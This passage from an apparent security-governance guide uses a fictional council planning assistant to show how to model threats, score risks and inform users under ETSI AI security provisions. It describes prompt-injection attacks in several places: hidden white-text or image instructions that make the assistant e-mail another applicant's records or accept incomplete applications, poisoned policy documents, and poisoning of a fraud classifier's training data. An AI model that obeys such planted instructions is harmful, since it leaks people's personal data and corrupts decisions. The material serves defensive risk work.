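Commitment 8 does not apply to the council. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in scope, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the code binds only its signatories. The same study found only three risk-assessment provisions that apply to deployers, in a sample where ten provisions, a third of the total, came from the UK. A council that wants a clear allocation of responsibility will therefore probably have to write its own.

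The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8 from its wording, context and purpose. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification is greatest, and supplies a detailed checklist for that measure. If providers need this much help with an explicit allocation of responsibility, other organisations are unlikely to work one out from the title of Principle 4.

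The case for allocating responsibility clearly rests more on experience than on measurement. The Commission's report relates Commitment 8 to best practice in other safety-critical industries. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, concluded from discussions with practitioners that the decision-makers closest to where a risk arises should own it, with expert challenge from a separate team. It found that problems "may persist or recur" where several teams share responsibility and nobody is accountable from end to end. These conclusions are informed opinion and do not come from comparing firms with and without such arrangements, but they fit the council example, where nobody reviewed the change of model.

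### Blame without control

Naming someone as responsible can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system over which they had little control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

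The planning assistant could easily produce such a case. A caseworker approves an e-mail with an attachment labelled as a site plan. The file is another applicant's record, which the assistant attached because of an instruction hidden in white text in a PDF. The log names her as the approver, and the council reports "human error". Yet she couldn't see the instruction, didn't choose the design and had no power to remove the assistant's access to e-mail, so she was in charge only on paper. The guide covers part of this danger by warning against overburdening reviewers and conditioning them to click an approve button. Better design of the human check would help, but the log would still name the caseworker as the approver.

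This objection is an argument against giving people responsibility without power, not against naming anyone. If nobody is named, blame may still fall on the caseworker, because hers is the only name on record. The remedy is to decide in advance who answers for what, and to match each person's responsibility to what they control.

British financial regulation offers a precedent for holding people responsible for what they control. According to the CII, the professional body for insurance, senior managers have statements setting out which parts of the business they are responsible for managing, and larger firms also keep a map of reporting lines. Under an older rule in the PRA's *SYSC Senior Management Arrangements, Systems and Controls sourcebook*, a non-executive director's liability was "limited by the role that he undertakes".

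This reply is convincing only if the powers are real. A head of planning who can't delay the launch or pay for testing is still a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Measure 8.2 on resources therefore matters as much as the list of posts. Even with those powers, she can't control how the provider trained its model, but she can answer for deciding to use it for this purpose while aware of what the council didn't know about it.

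For each person it holds responsible, the council could ask whether that person could have both found out about the problem and stopped it. If not, the responsibility belongs to someone more senior. The caseworker would then answer for reading what she approves and reporting anything odd, and the head of planning would answer for the decision to let an assistant that reads strangers' documents send e-mail.

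## Modelling the threats

Once the council has decided to build the planning assistant, it needs a threat model, which is a written account of what could attack the system, how, with what effect, and what the council does about it. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires threat analysis but only recommends reviewing it regularly and covering AI-specific attacks. On a literal reading, an organisation could conform by analysing threats such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers and leaving out the AI model.

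That reading is hard to defend, because Provision 5.1.2-2 requires the system to withstand adversarial attacks, and an organisation can't show this without first working out which attacks to expect. Provision 5.1.2-4 also requires an assessment of the AI-specific risks of outside components, which for the council include the rented model. An assessor who finds no AI attacks in a threat model should ask for the written reason for leaving them out.

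### Which changes reopen the threat model

Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling for any security risk that arises when someone adds or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life. Regular reviews are only recommended, which is slightly odd. The provision goes further than the ETSI standard's definition of threat modelling, which places the work in the design and development phases. An organisation that stops updating its threat model at launch will no longer conform once it changes a setting in a way that creates a security risk.

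In one example from the ETSI guide, a chatbot's operator lets users leave feedback, and the new input field gives attackers another place to inject malicious content. In another, a new threshold or table of geolocation risks in a fraud detection system may let attackers bypass the model.

Repeating the whole exercise after every change would be wasteful. The council could instead ask four questions about each change and keep the dated answers:

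- Will the assistant read anything new?
- Will it be able to do anything new?
- Will anybody new be able to use it?
- Will it be able to reach any new records?

A "yes" to any of these questions means reworking the parts of the threat model that the change affects. A new version of the AI model should always count as a "yes".

The provision covers settings but not content. Adding a document to the council's policy library changes what the assistant reads without changing any setting. Nobody will reopen a threat model for every new document, so the library needs its own approval rule.

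### The procedure

1. **Draw the data flows.** A data flow diagram shows external entities (people and systems outside the organisation's control), processes, data stores and the flows between them. For the planning assistant, the external entities are applicants, the model provider and the websites from which the council copies policy documents. The processes are the upload page, the program that extracts text from PDFs, the assistant and the e-mail service. The stores hold uploads, case records, policy documents and logs.
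2. **Mark where untrusted data enters.** Uploads, the chat window and the policy websites are obvious. The case records are easier to miss, because they look internal. They contain letters from objectors, so a stranger's text can reach the assistant from the council's own database.
3. **List the assets.** These include applicants' files, objectors' personal details, the accuracy of recommendations, the council's e-mail account and its budget for the model.
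4. **Enumerate the threats.** According to ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a threat consists of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on that asset. This gives a simple test for each entry. "Prompt injection" fails it, while "an applicant gets the assistant to e-mail out another applicant's file" passes.
5. **Record likelihood, impact and mitigation.** The people doing this should judge their own system and not copy a rating from a catalogue. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rates "token wasting" as more severe where an attacker needs no privileges than where the attacker needs high ones.
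6. **Turn each mitigation into a test.** "Restrict e-mail" is an intention. "Upload this PDF and check that nothing reaches this address" is something a tester can do on Monday and repeat after every change.

The guide recommends that threat models include functions the organisation doesn't use. If the council sends only text to a model that also accepts images, its threat model should cover what happens if someone manages to send the model an image.

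### Which catalogue to use

Analysts work from catalogues of threats because nobody thinks of every attack unaided. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Analysts ask which of the six could affect each element in the diagram.

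| Catalogue | What it supplies | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six kinds of threat to look for at each element of the diagram | First, for any system |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques, with case studies and mitigations | To plan tests, or to show a sceptical manager that an attack has worked elsewhere |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Threats to AI systems, with matching controls | To find mitigations, including for systems without a language model |
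| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten ranked risks, with attack scenarios and mitigations | To check that a threat model for a language-model system has no large holes |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten risks of systems that act through tools | When the system can send, buy, change or delete something |
| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Names and definitions of attacks, sorted by type of AI, life-cycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | To settle what to call an attack, and for classifiers |

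The council should start modelling threats to the planning assistant with STRIDE, check the result against both OWASP top tens, and use ATLAS when it writes the tests. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, has written scripts that emulate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. It planned to publish the code.

These catalogues change quickly, so a threat model should record which edition it used. ATLAS had 33 case studies and 26 mitigations in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and a later count by the training body EC-Council gives 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for instance, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help in estimating likelihood, although a technique that has only worked in a laboratory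 may still work against the council.

NIST published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), in March 2025. The ETSI standard still lists the 2023 edition, but only as background reading, so organisations can use the newer one. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the 2025 edition distinguishes predictive from generative AI, which makes it easy to skip the half that doesn't apply.

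OWASP revised its list of risks for language models in 2026. According to SC Media, prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than it needs). The remaining risks, in order, are supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption (running up costs or exhausting capacity), misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the system's instructions, weaknesses in the numerical index used to search documents, and careless handling of the model's output. According to OWASP (2026), the project tested its community's judgement against thousands of real incidents.

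Expert judgement and the incident record disagree about the top entry, prompt injection, because few incidents of it have been recorded. Invicti, a security vendor, reports that OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that the count is low because organisations defend against the attack. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims never noticed the hidden instructions. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

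OWASP (2025) also based its list of agent risks on incidents. The first entry, agent goal hijack, cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the second and third entries as the misuse of legitimate tools and the abuse of inherited credentials. All three apply to an assistant that reads strangers' PDFs and has an e-mail account.

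### The planning assistant's threat model

The first page of the council's threat model gives the date, the owner (the chief information security officer), the version of the rented model and the settings in force. In the first release, the assistant receives only the text of each PDF, and image input is off. The council is fictional, and the ratings below are invented and provisional.

| Threat | What happens | STRIDE; OWASP category | Likelihood; impact | Mitigation | Test |
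|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile PDF steals a file | White text tells the assistant to e-mail another applicant's record | Information disclosure; prompt injection and excessive agency | Medium; high | Strip invisible text from uploads. Let the assistant e-mail only the applicant whose case is open, with files from that case | Hide an instruction to send a dummy record to a test address. Nothing should arrive |
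| Hostile PDF wins acceptance | White text tells the assistant to accept an incomplete application | Tampering; prompt injection | High; medium | Check fees, signatures and compulsory documents in ordinary code that the assistant can't overrule | Submit an application with no site plan and a hidden instruction to accept it. The system should return it |
| Impostor in the chat | A user poses as another applicant and asks for that person's file | Spoofing; sensitive information disclosure | Medium; high | Limit look-ups to the signed-in user's own case | Sign in as one test applicant and ask for another's file in 20 different ways |
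| Flood of uploads | Someone submits thousands of very long PDFs and uses up the budget | Denial of service; unbounded consumption | Medium; low | Cap file size, uploads per account and daily spending | Exceed each cap on a test copy. Other users should notice nothing |
| Unexplained e-mail | A file goes astray and nobody can prove whether a caseworker or the assistant sent it | Repudiation; no close match | Medium; medium | Give the assistant its own account and log what it read before each action | Trace ten test e-mails to a sender and a source document |
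| Altered records | A hidden instruction makes the assistant change or delete a case record | Elevation of privilege; excessive agency | Low; high | Give the assistant read-only access | Try to edit a record from the assistant's account. The attempt should fail |
| Replaced model | The provider substitutes a version that obeys hidden instructions more readily | Tampering; supply chain | Medium; high | Fix the version, and repeat these tests before accepting another | Select a new version on the test copy. Release should stop until the tests pass |
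| Poisoned policy document | Someone plants a false rule in a document that the assistant consults | Tampering; data and model poisoning | Low; high | Have a second person approve every change and keep old versions | Try to add a false rule without approval. Then add one with approval and time its removal |

A poisoned policy document affects every case until someone notices, whereas a hostile PDF affects only its own case and perhaps one other. Invicti points out that an injection in a document store persists after the session ends. At 4,000 applications a year, a false rule that survives for three weeks could influence about 230 recommendations.

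The ETSI standard's definition of data poisoning doesn't cover this last threat. The definition applies only to training sets, and the assistant looks things up in the policy library without being trained on it. A council that checked its system for data poisoning in ETSI's sense would find none and might leave the row out.

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the OWASP list as a coverage checklist, which is the best use for it here. The table covers six of the ten categories. Misinformation without an attacker is outside the scope of the ETSI standard, though the council will want to deal with it anyway. The remaining three concern whether a user could get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions, whether the search index for the policy library has weaknesses, and whether the council's website would run code that appeared in an answer. The council should add a row for each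 of these three or write a sentence on why it doesn't need one.

### Switching on image input

Six months later, the planning department wants the assistant to look at site plans, so somebody changes one setting. Under provision 5.1.3-1.1, the council has to consider the security risks of this change. The assistant will now read material it did not read before.

| Threat | What changes |
|---|---|
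| Hostile PDF steals a file | Faint lettering in a photograph can now carry the instruction, and stripping invisible text from the PDF won't remove it. The limits on e-mail still work. The tester adds a photograph to the test set |
| Hostile PDF wins acceptance | The instruction has the same new route. Ordinary code can still check that a plan is present, but not what it shows |
| Flood of uploads | Images may cost more to process than text, so they need their own cap |
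| Unexplained e-mail | The log has to keep each image as the model received it |
| Retouched site plan (new) | An applicant moves a boundary line so that the assistant misreads it. A caseworker compares the boundary with the official map. The tester shifts the line in ten plans and counts how many the assistant accepts |

The rows on impostors and altered records don't change, because their mitigations don't depend on what the assistant reads. The row on the replaced model keeps its mitigation, with the new image tests added. The policy row also stays the same, as long as the library remains text only.

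The hostile PDF shows why it helps to record mitigations separately. One of the two defences against file theft relied on recognising the hidden text and failed as soon as the input changed. The other, which restricts what the assistant can do, still works. According to Invicti, hiding instructions in images, audio or video is an increasingly viable method of attack that most organisations do not defend against.

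### A fraud-detection classifier

A bank's fraud classifier needs a very different threat model. It reads numbers such as the amount, time and place of a payment, and returns a score. It can't follow instructions hidden in text or send an e-mail, so most of the threats in the council's table don't apply.

Some attacks target a system's training. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud classifier every month and treats undisputed payments as honest. A criminal can open accounts, make hundreds of small purchases in an unusual pattern and never dispute them. After a few months, the classifier has learned that the pattern is normal, and the criminal uses it with stolen cards. A diagram of the live system alone wouldn't show this route, because the attack enters through the training data.

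The ETSI guide recommends that a threat model for fraud detection cover the development environment as well as the live system. Its list includes poisoning, tampering with the model and serialisation attacks, in which a saved model file runs malicious code when someone opens it. At run time, the main threat is evasion, such as splitting a large payment into several that each stay below the threshold. The guide also lists extraction, inversion and inference, and suggests giving high priority to evasion and to poisoning that plants a backdoor.

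A threat list compiled from research papers is likely to be skewed. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. The bank should work from its own data flows to identify threats and use the NIST taxonomy or the AI Exchange to check for gaps.

### How complete and consistent threat models are

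Two studies from 2026 measured what threat modelling misses, and both found large gaps. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested two tools on a practice banking application with 63 deliberate vulnerabilities. They gave the tools the application's architecture and data flows, and an expert counted how many vulnerabilities the resulting threats covered. Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool covered 35 and missed all ten that involved the AI customer-support feature. ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, built on the language model GPT-5, covered 46 from the diagram alone and 58 at best, including all ten.

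The comparison makes ThreMoLIA look slightly better than it is. Its best score merges two configurations, and the measure doesn't penalise irrelevant threats. The model may also have seen the practice application in training, although the researchers renamed it. These problems don't improve the Microsoft tool's poor result, and STRIDE alone is not enough for an AI system.

Methods designed for AI have gaps too. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to a real system that resembles the planning assistant. The system uses three components based on language models to read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and write market reports. Nine categories in the 2025 edition of the OWASP list applied to this system. Two methods covered four of the nine, and the third covered three, missing prompt injection.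 None of the methods covered supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage or misinformation.

The researchers studied only one system and counted only clear matches. The pattern should still worry the council, because excessive agency is what lets an attacker steal a file with a hidden sentence. A team that relied on any of the three methods could have described the hostile PDF in detail without asking why the assistant can send e-mail at all.

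Consistency is also poor. ThreMoLIA covered 54 vulnerabilities with one extra piece of documentation and 52 with two. Merging the results gave 58, so each configuration missed some that the other found. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. Newer models may well do better than those in either study.

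Language models also suggest threats that don't exist. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports a pilot with 41 participants, which found more false threats in the groups that had a model's advice. All 21 participants with access to a model accepted its first answer, and only two of them had hands-on experience of security. *ThreatForest* (2026), which presents a tool that generates attack trees, warns that its models can invent threats or attack steps that don't apply to the system.

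The council should have people write the first list, run a language model over the same diagram two or three times, and merge the results. Someone who knows the system should then trace each new threat along the diagram and delete those with no route. Reading 30 suggestions and rejecting 20 takes an afternoon, which is worthwhile if it avoids missing an important threat.

These studies show that threat models are often incomplete and that combining several methods finds more threats. None of them measured whether organisations with better threat models suffer fewer attacks.

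### What a poor threat model looks like

A poor threat model for the planning assistant might contain this entry: "Prompt injection. Likelihood: medium. Impact: high. Mitigation: guardrails and staff awareness." The entry is defensible, but it could apply to any chatbot. It is too vague for developers to act on or testers to check because it doesn't identify who injects what, where it enters or what the attacker gains.

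Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest three qualities that would have helped. A useful description pinpoints the design flaw and includes a mitigation, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. The council's entry on the stolen file has all three qualities in a few lines.

Missing data flows are harder to spot than vague wording, because a long list of threats can look thorough without them. An assessor can pick three threats and ask someone to trace each on the diagram. If there is no diagram, whoever wrote the list probably copied it from a catalogue, which won't include routes peculiar to this system, such as objectors' letters in the case records. A diagram doesn't guarantee completeness. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier work in which written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes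 more useful than diagrams for judging coverage, so the council should keep both.

Without a date, nobody can tell whether the threat model describes the assistant before or after the council switched on image input, and without an owner, nobody is responsible for finding out. The seven developers whom Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed wanted clear ownership, templates, short training sessions and a link to the ticketing system they already used. They had read a report on the methods but not applied them, so these are first impressions, but the council can easily act on them by opening a ticket for each mitigation, assigning it to a named person and closing it only when the test passes.

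## Scoring the risks, choosing controls and passing on what remains

The council's threat model gives a mitigation for each of its eight threats, but the council may not be able to afford every mitigation. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they have found, taking into account cost and their risk tolerance (the level of risk the organisation has decided to accept).

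The provision doesn't prescribe a scoring method or require an organisation to write down its risk tolerance. Without a written tolerance, an assessor has nothing to compare the controls with, so almost any choice of controls conforms. The ETSI guide warns that a vague tolerance can lead an organisation to prioritise the wrong controls. The council might write, "No single threat may have more than a 5 per cent chance of costing us over £100,000 in a year." An assessor can check a proposal against that limit, but not against a statement such as "the council has a low appetite for cyber risk".

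### ETSI's scoring method

The usual way to score a risk is to rate its likelihood and impact on short scales and combine the two. ETSI's (2025) version, the threat, vulnerability and risk analysis (TVRA) method in TS 102 165-1, rates each from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. A product of 1 or 2 is a minor risk, 3 or 4 is major, and 6 or 9 is critical.

Estimating the likelihood takes most of the work. The analyst first adds up points for the difficulty of the attack. The table shows these points, based on illustrative judgements, for an attack in which a hostile PDF makes the planning assistant leak another applicant's records, with and without a filter that scans uploads for hidden instructions.

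| Factor | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited, since anyone can upload: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 4 | 10 |

A total of 9 or less means the attack requires only "basic" ability, and 10 to 13 means "enhanced basic". The analyst then rates the attackers' motivation and capability. Someone interested in the council's records but with few resources poses a "low" threat. ETSI's tables turn these ratings into a likelihood of 3 without the filter and 2 with it. If the council rates the impact as high (3), the risk scores 9 without the filter and 6 with it, and both scores are critical.

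TVRA treats impact as "mostly immutable" unless the system's design or purpose changes. Restricting the assistant to the records of the open case would be such a change. A hostile PDF could then expose only what is in that case, such as an objector's phone number, and the impact might fall to low (1).

The method needs no incident data, so a council that has none can use it. It also leaves a record of each judgement, so anyone who disagrees with "proficient" can replace it and see whether the result changes. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, similarly describes matrices as simple to use and says they make an assessment more structured and transparent.

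### What goes wrong when people multiply ranks

The scores from 1 to 3 are ranks, so they show which of two things is greater but not by how much. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but multiplying the numbers assigned to them seems plausible.

Rankings can even put the smaller risk first. Krisper repeats an example in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A matrix from an American military standard rates the first as medium and the second as high, because each one-ounce spill is negligible. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

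*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Six years later, *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* found little sign in the public-health literature that anyone had acted on Cox's concerns.

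Two of these faults show up in the council's scores. If attempts rose from two a year to twenty, the uncontrolled risk would still score 9, because that is the top of the scale. A second analyst, thinking of an objector's medical details, might rate the impact of the restricted system as medium instead of low. That would double the same system's score from 3 to 6 and move it from major to critical.

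New Zealand government advice, *Using risk scales and matrices*, recommends that organisations use quantitative methods if they have approved ones, and otherwise use matrices with properly defined categories. The council could first use a matrix to sort its eight threats, then put money figures on the highest-rated ones and on any that would be expensive to mitigate.

### Putting the risk in pounds

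The expected annual loss is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the loss from each success. Suppose that the council expects two hostile PDFs a year, that half of them succeed, and that each success costs £60,000 in investigation, legal advice and staff time:

2 × 0.5 × £60,000 = £60,000 a year

The estimate assumes that the council already strips invisible text from uploads, which costs very little. Attackers can still succeed by hiding instructions elsewhere, such as in the small print on page 60 of a drainage report.

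The council is considering two controls. Restricting the assistant to the open case costs £8,000 a year and cuts the loss from each success to £5,000. The filter costs £15,000 a year and cuts the success rate to 10 per cent.

| Controls | TVRA score | Expected loss | Cost of controls | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (critical) | £60,000 | £0 | £60,000 |
| Access restriction | 3 (major) | £5,000 | £8,000 | £13,000 |
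| Filter | 6 (critical) | £12,000 | £15,000 | £27,000 |
| Both | 2 (minor) | £1,000 | £23,000 | £24,000 |

Either control pays for itself if the council buys only that one. The access restriction saves £55,000 a year and the filter saves £48,000. The council can't save both amounts in full, because they add up to £103,000, which is more than it stood to lose. Once access is restricted, the filter saves only £4,000 a year and costs £15,000.

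The order in which the council buys controls can also lead it to overspend. If it installs the filter first, the restriction still looks worthwhile because it costs £8,000 and saves another £11,000. But with both controls, the council pays a total of £24,000 a year when it could have paid £13,000. It should therefore compare whole sets of controls. ETSI similarly requires analysts who combine countermeasures to repeat the TVRA to find the residual risk.

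Adding the filter to the restriction lowers the risk rating from major to minor but leaves the council £11,000 a year worse off. TVRA includes a cost-benefit step, but it rates factors such as delays to a standard and market acceptance on fixed scales, which suit people who write standards better than a council with a budget.

Expected loss is an average, so losses in some years can be much higher. If the two attempts are independent, there is a 25 per cent chance that both succeed and cost the council £120,000, which is well outside its written tolerance. The filter alone cuts that chance to 1 per cent. With the restriction alone, two successful attempts would cost £10,000. Either control would therefore meet the tolerance, but the restriction costs less.

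### How far to trust the figures

A council that has never detected a hostile PDF doesn't know that it will receive two a year. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a well-established framework, also multiplies the frequency of losses by their size, but *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) notes that FAIR does not prescribe a complete procedure for obtaining the data. In a reply to this kind of objection that appears in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), Hubbard and Seiersen argue that a measurement is any observation that reduces uncertainty. On that view, a carefully judged range such as "between one and five attempts a year" is a measurement even without an exact count, but the argument does little to justify a single figure of two.

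Some inputs are also harder to estimate than others. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. The experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts each would make and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't go above 1 and the other quantities have no such limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. For the council, the finding suggests checking the two attempts and the £60,000 before the 50 per cent.

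Break-even points show how wrong an estimate can be before the decision changes. The access restriction saves £27,500 per attempt, so it pays for itself if the council faces at least one attempt every three years. Once access is restricted, the filter saves £2,000 per attempt and needs at least eight attempts a year to pay for itself. The council doesn't have to know whether the true number is one or five a year, because in either case the restriction pays for itself and the filter doesn't.

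The £60,000 is only the council's loss. The table leaves out harm to other people, such as an objector whose medical details leak. The council can't legally ignore that harm. ETSI points out that regulation can require security measures even where the risk calculation suggests otherwise, and gives the EU's data protection law as an example. The council can therefore use expected loss only to choose between lawful options.

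### If attackers adapt

The calculation so far has assumed a constant rate of attempts, but ETSI notes that a visibly successful attack can motivate copycats. Suppose somebody explains on a local forum how to fool the planning assistant, and attempts rise to 20 a year.

The filter also gives less protection than it appears to, because an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success per upload can try again with different wording. Ten independent tries give a 65 per cent chance that at least one works. The last column assumes that attackers have learned to evade the filter and that 40 per cent of attempts succeed.

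| Controls | Total per year, 2 attempts | 20 attempts, filter still effective | 20 attempts, attackers evade the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £60,000 | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| Access restriction | £13,000 | £58,000 | £58,000 |
| Filter | £27,000 | £135,000 | £495,000 |
| Both | £24,000 | £33,000 | £63,000 |

The extra attempts make the filter worth buying on top of the restriction as long as it keeps working, but if attackers learn to evade it, it again costs more than it saves. Relying on the filter alone is dangerous because the council's loss then depends on how clever the attackers are, whereas the restriction limits the damage even if the attack isn't recognised.

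An attacker who can't obtain other people's files may instead try to get an incomplete application accepted, and restricting access won't prevent that. The council should assess that threat separately.

### The same threat in two uses

The risk rating for a model depends on how the model is used. The ETSI guide, for example, rates indirect prompt injection in a chatbot as high risk when the chatbot handles recruitment and low risk when it summarises internal documents. The guide doesn't explain the difference, but it is probably because the recruitment chatbot reads documents written by job applicants, who have a motive to influence the result, while internal documents are written by staff. A bad hiring decision also usually does more harm than a bad summary.

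The planning assistant is much closer to the recruitment case, because strangers with money at stake write what it reads. The council could reasonably give a low risk rating to a tool that only summarised its own minutes, but not to one that summarised case files, because those contain objectors' letters. The council should ask who wrote the text and what the system can do after reading it, and rescore the risk when it puts the same model to a new use.

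### Telling operators and users what remains

The Developer cannot resolve every threat, and prompt injection is the clearest example. Provision 5.1.3-2 requires the Developer to tell System Operators about unresolved threats so that the operators can include them in their threat models. System Operators must then tell End-users, though the provision only recommends giving details.

For a chatbot that summarises documents, the ETSI guide suggests warning operators about indirect prompt injection so that they can introduce PDF checks and reviews. For fraud detection, it suggests telling operators about the remaining risk of evasion so that they can monitor inputs for suspicious patterns.

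A provider that writes "the model may be vulnerable to prompt injection" has arguably met the mandatory part of the provision, but the council can't do much with that sentence. It should ask the provider:

- which version of the model the provider tested, and with which safeguards switched on
- how often attacks succeeded, and how many tries each attacker had
- whether the tests used documents and tools like the council's
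- what the provider recommends that operators do

The second question matters because a success rate that is low for one try can be high for ten, as with the filter. If the provider has no figures, the council should record the success rate as unknown and run its own tests.

Caseworkers and applicants need different notices, because they can do different things. The caseworkers' notice could read:

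> **Hidden instructions in documents**
>
> The planning assistant reads files from applicants and objectors. A file can contain instructions that you may not notice, and the assistant may follow them. We can't prevent this completely. The assistant can open only the case you are working on, but it could still reveal personal details from that case or wrongly recommend acceptance. Before you approve an e-mail, check the address and open every attachment. If something looks wrong, don't send the e-mail. Report it in the assistant's incident channel, and we will reply within two working days.

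The applicants' notice can be shorter:

> The planning assistant can make mistakes, and hidden text in a document can mislead it. Please don't enter personal details that your application doesn't need. If you receive someone else's information, tell us and don't pass it on. You can ask a planning officer to check any recommendation about your application.

A general warning about prompt injection tells attackers little they don't already know, because it is at the top of a public list of risks. Specific details might help them, so the council should leave out things like which phrases got past its tests.

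A notice is a weak control for the same reasons that staff training is. The council shouldn't count the notice as reducing the expected loss unless its staged incidents show that caseworkers act on it. It also shouldn't use the notice to shift the blame to caseworkers. Applicants who send in paper forms won't see either version of the notice, because the provision covers only End-users.

### "A higher level of risk will remain"

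Provision 5.1.3-4 of the ETSI standard recommends that Developers and System Operators continuously monitor and review their infrastructure "according to risk appetite". It adds that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. The standard doesn't specify the comparison, but it is presumably with conventional software.

The ETSI guide interprets the review broadly, to include new attacks, better mitigations and improved models. In its chatbot example, threat reports show that prompt injection has suddenly become popular among hackers, including a technique that uses emoticons to get past safety measures, so the organisation builds its own guardrails. In the fraud example, the supplier has trained a new version of its model to withstand evasion, and the organisation adopts it.

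ETSI's *Critical Security Controls for Effective Cyber Defence; Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2025) is hard to reconcile with the warning about higher risk, although the same technical committee produced both texts. It describes AI systems as "functionally indistinguishable from other networked computer-based systems" and concludes that existing security controls apply unchanged. The two texts are compatible if those controls are still necessary but leave more risk behind when applied to AI. However, "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, because an AI system can follow instructions hidden in the text it processes, whereas a conventional database doesn't act on the text it stores.

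The warning in 5.1.3-4 is useful to system designers. A council that expects some attacks to get past its filter will restrict the assistant's access to limit what those attacks can do.

After a leak, an operator could also use the same sentence as an excuse, arguing that some risk was to be expected under the standard. The monitoring is only a recommendation, and the operator sets its own risk appetite. But the real loophole is in 5.1.3-1.3, because an organisation that declares a high tolerance can justify weak controls whether or not the standard states that risk remains. Other provisions narrow this loophole because they apply whatever the operator's tolerance. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires systems to withstand attack, and 5.1.2-6 limits their permissions to what they need. ETSI could have narrowed it further by requiring operators to record each residual risk and the name of the person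 who accepted it.

The council can do this voluntarily. Its entry for the hostile PDF might read: "The expected loss is £5,000 a year with access restricted. A successful attack can expose personal details from one case. The head of planning has accepted this risk. We will reopen the decision if we find eight or more attempts in a year, if the assistant gains access to anything new, or if the model changes."

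The figure of eight comes from the filter's break-even point. To use it, the council has to count all attempts, including failed ones, which the access restriction doesn't do. Someone could search the stored uploads for hidden instructions once a month, which would cost much less than filtering every upload. The search will miss some attempts, so the council should treat the count as a minimum and reconsider the filter before the count reaches eight.

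## Designing the system to withstand attack and failure

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires Developers and System Operators to design and implement AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The ETSI standard doesn't define "withstand" or specify how many attacks may succeed, how strong an attacker the system must face, or how long it may be out of action. Two assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same planning assistant.

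Designers can build several layers of defence so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next, though they cannot promise to stop every attack.

### Checks on data and inputs

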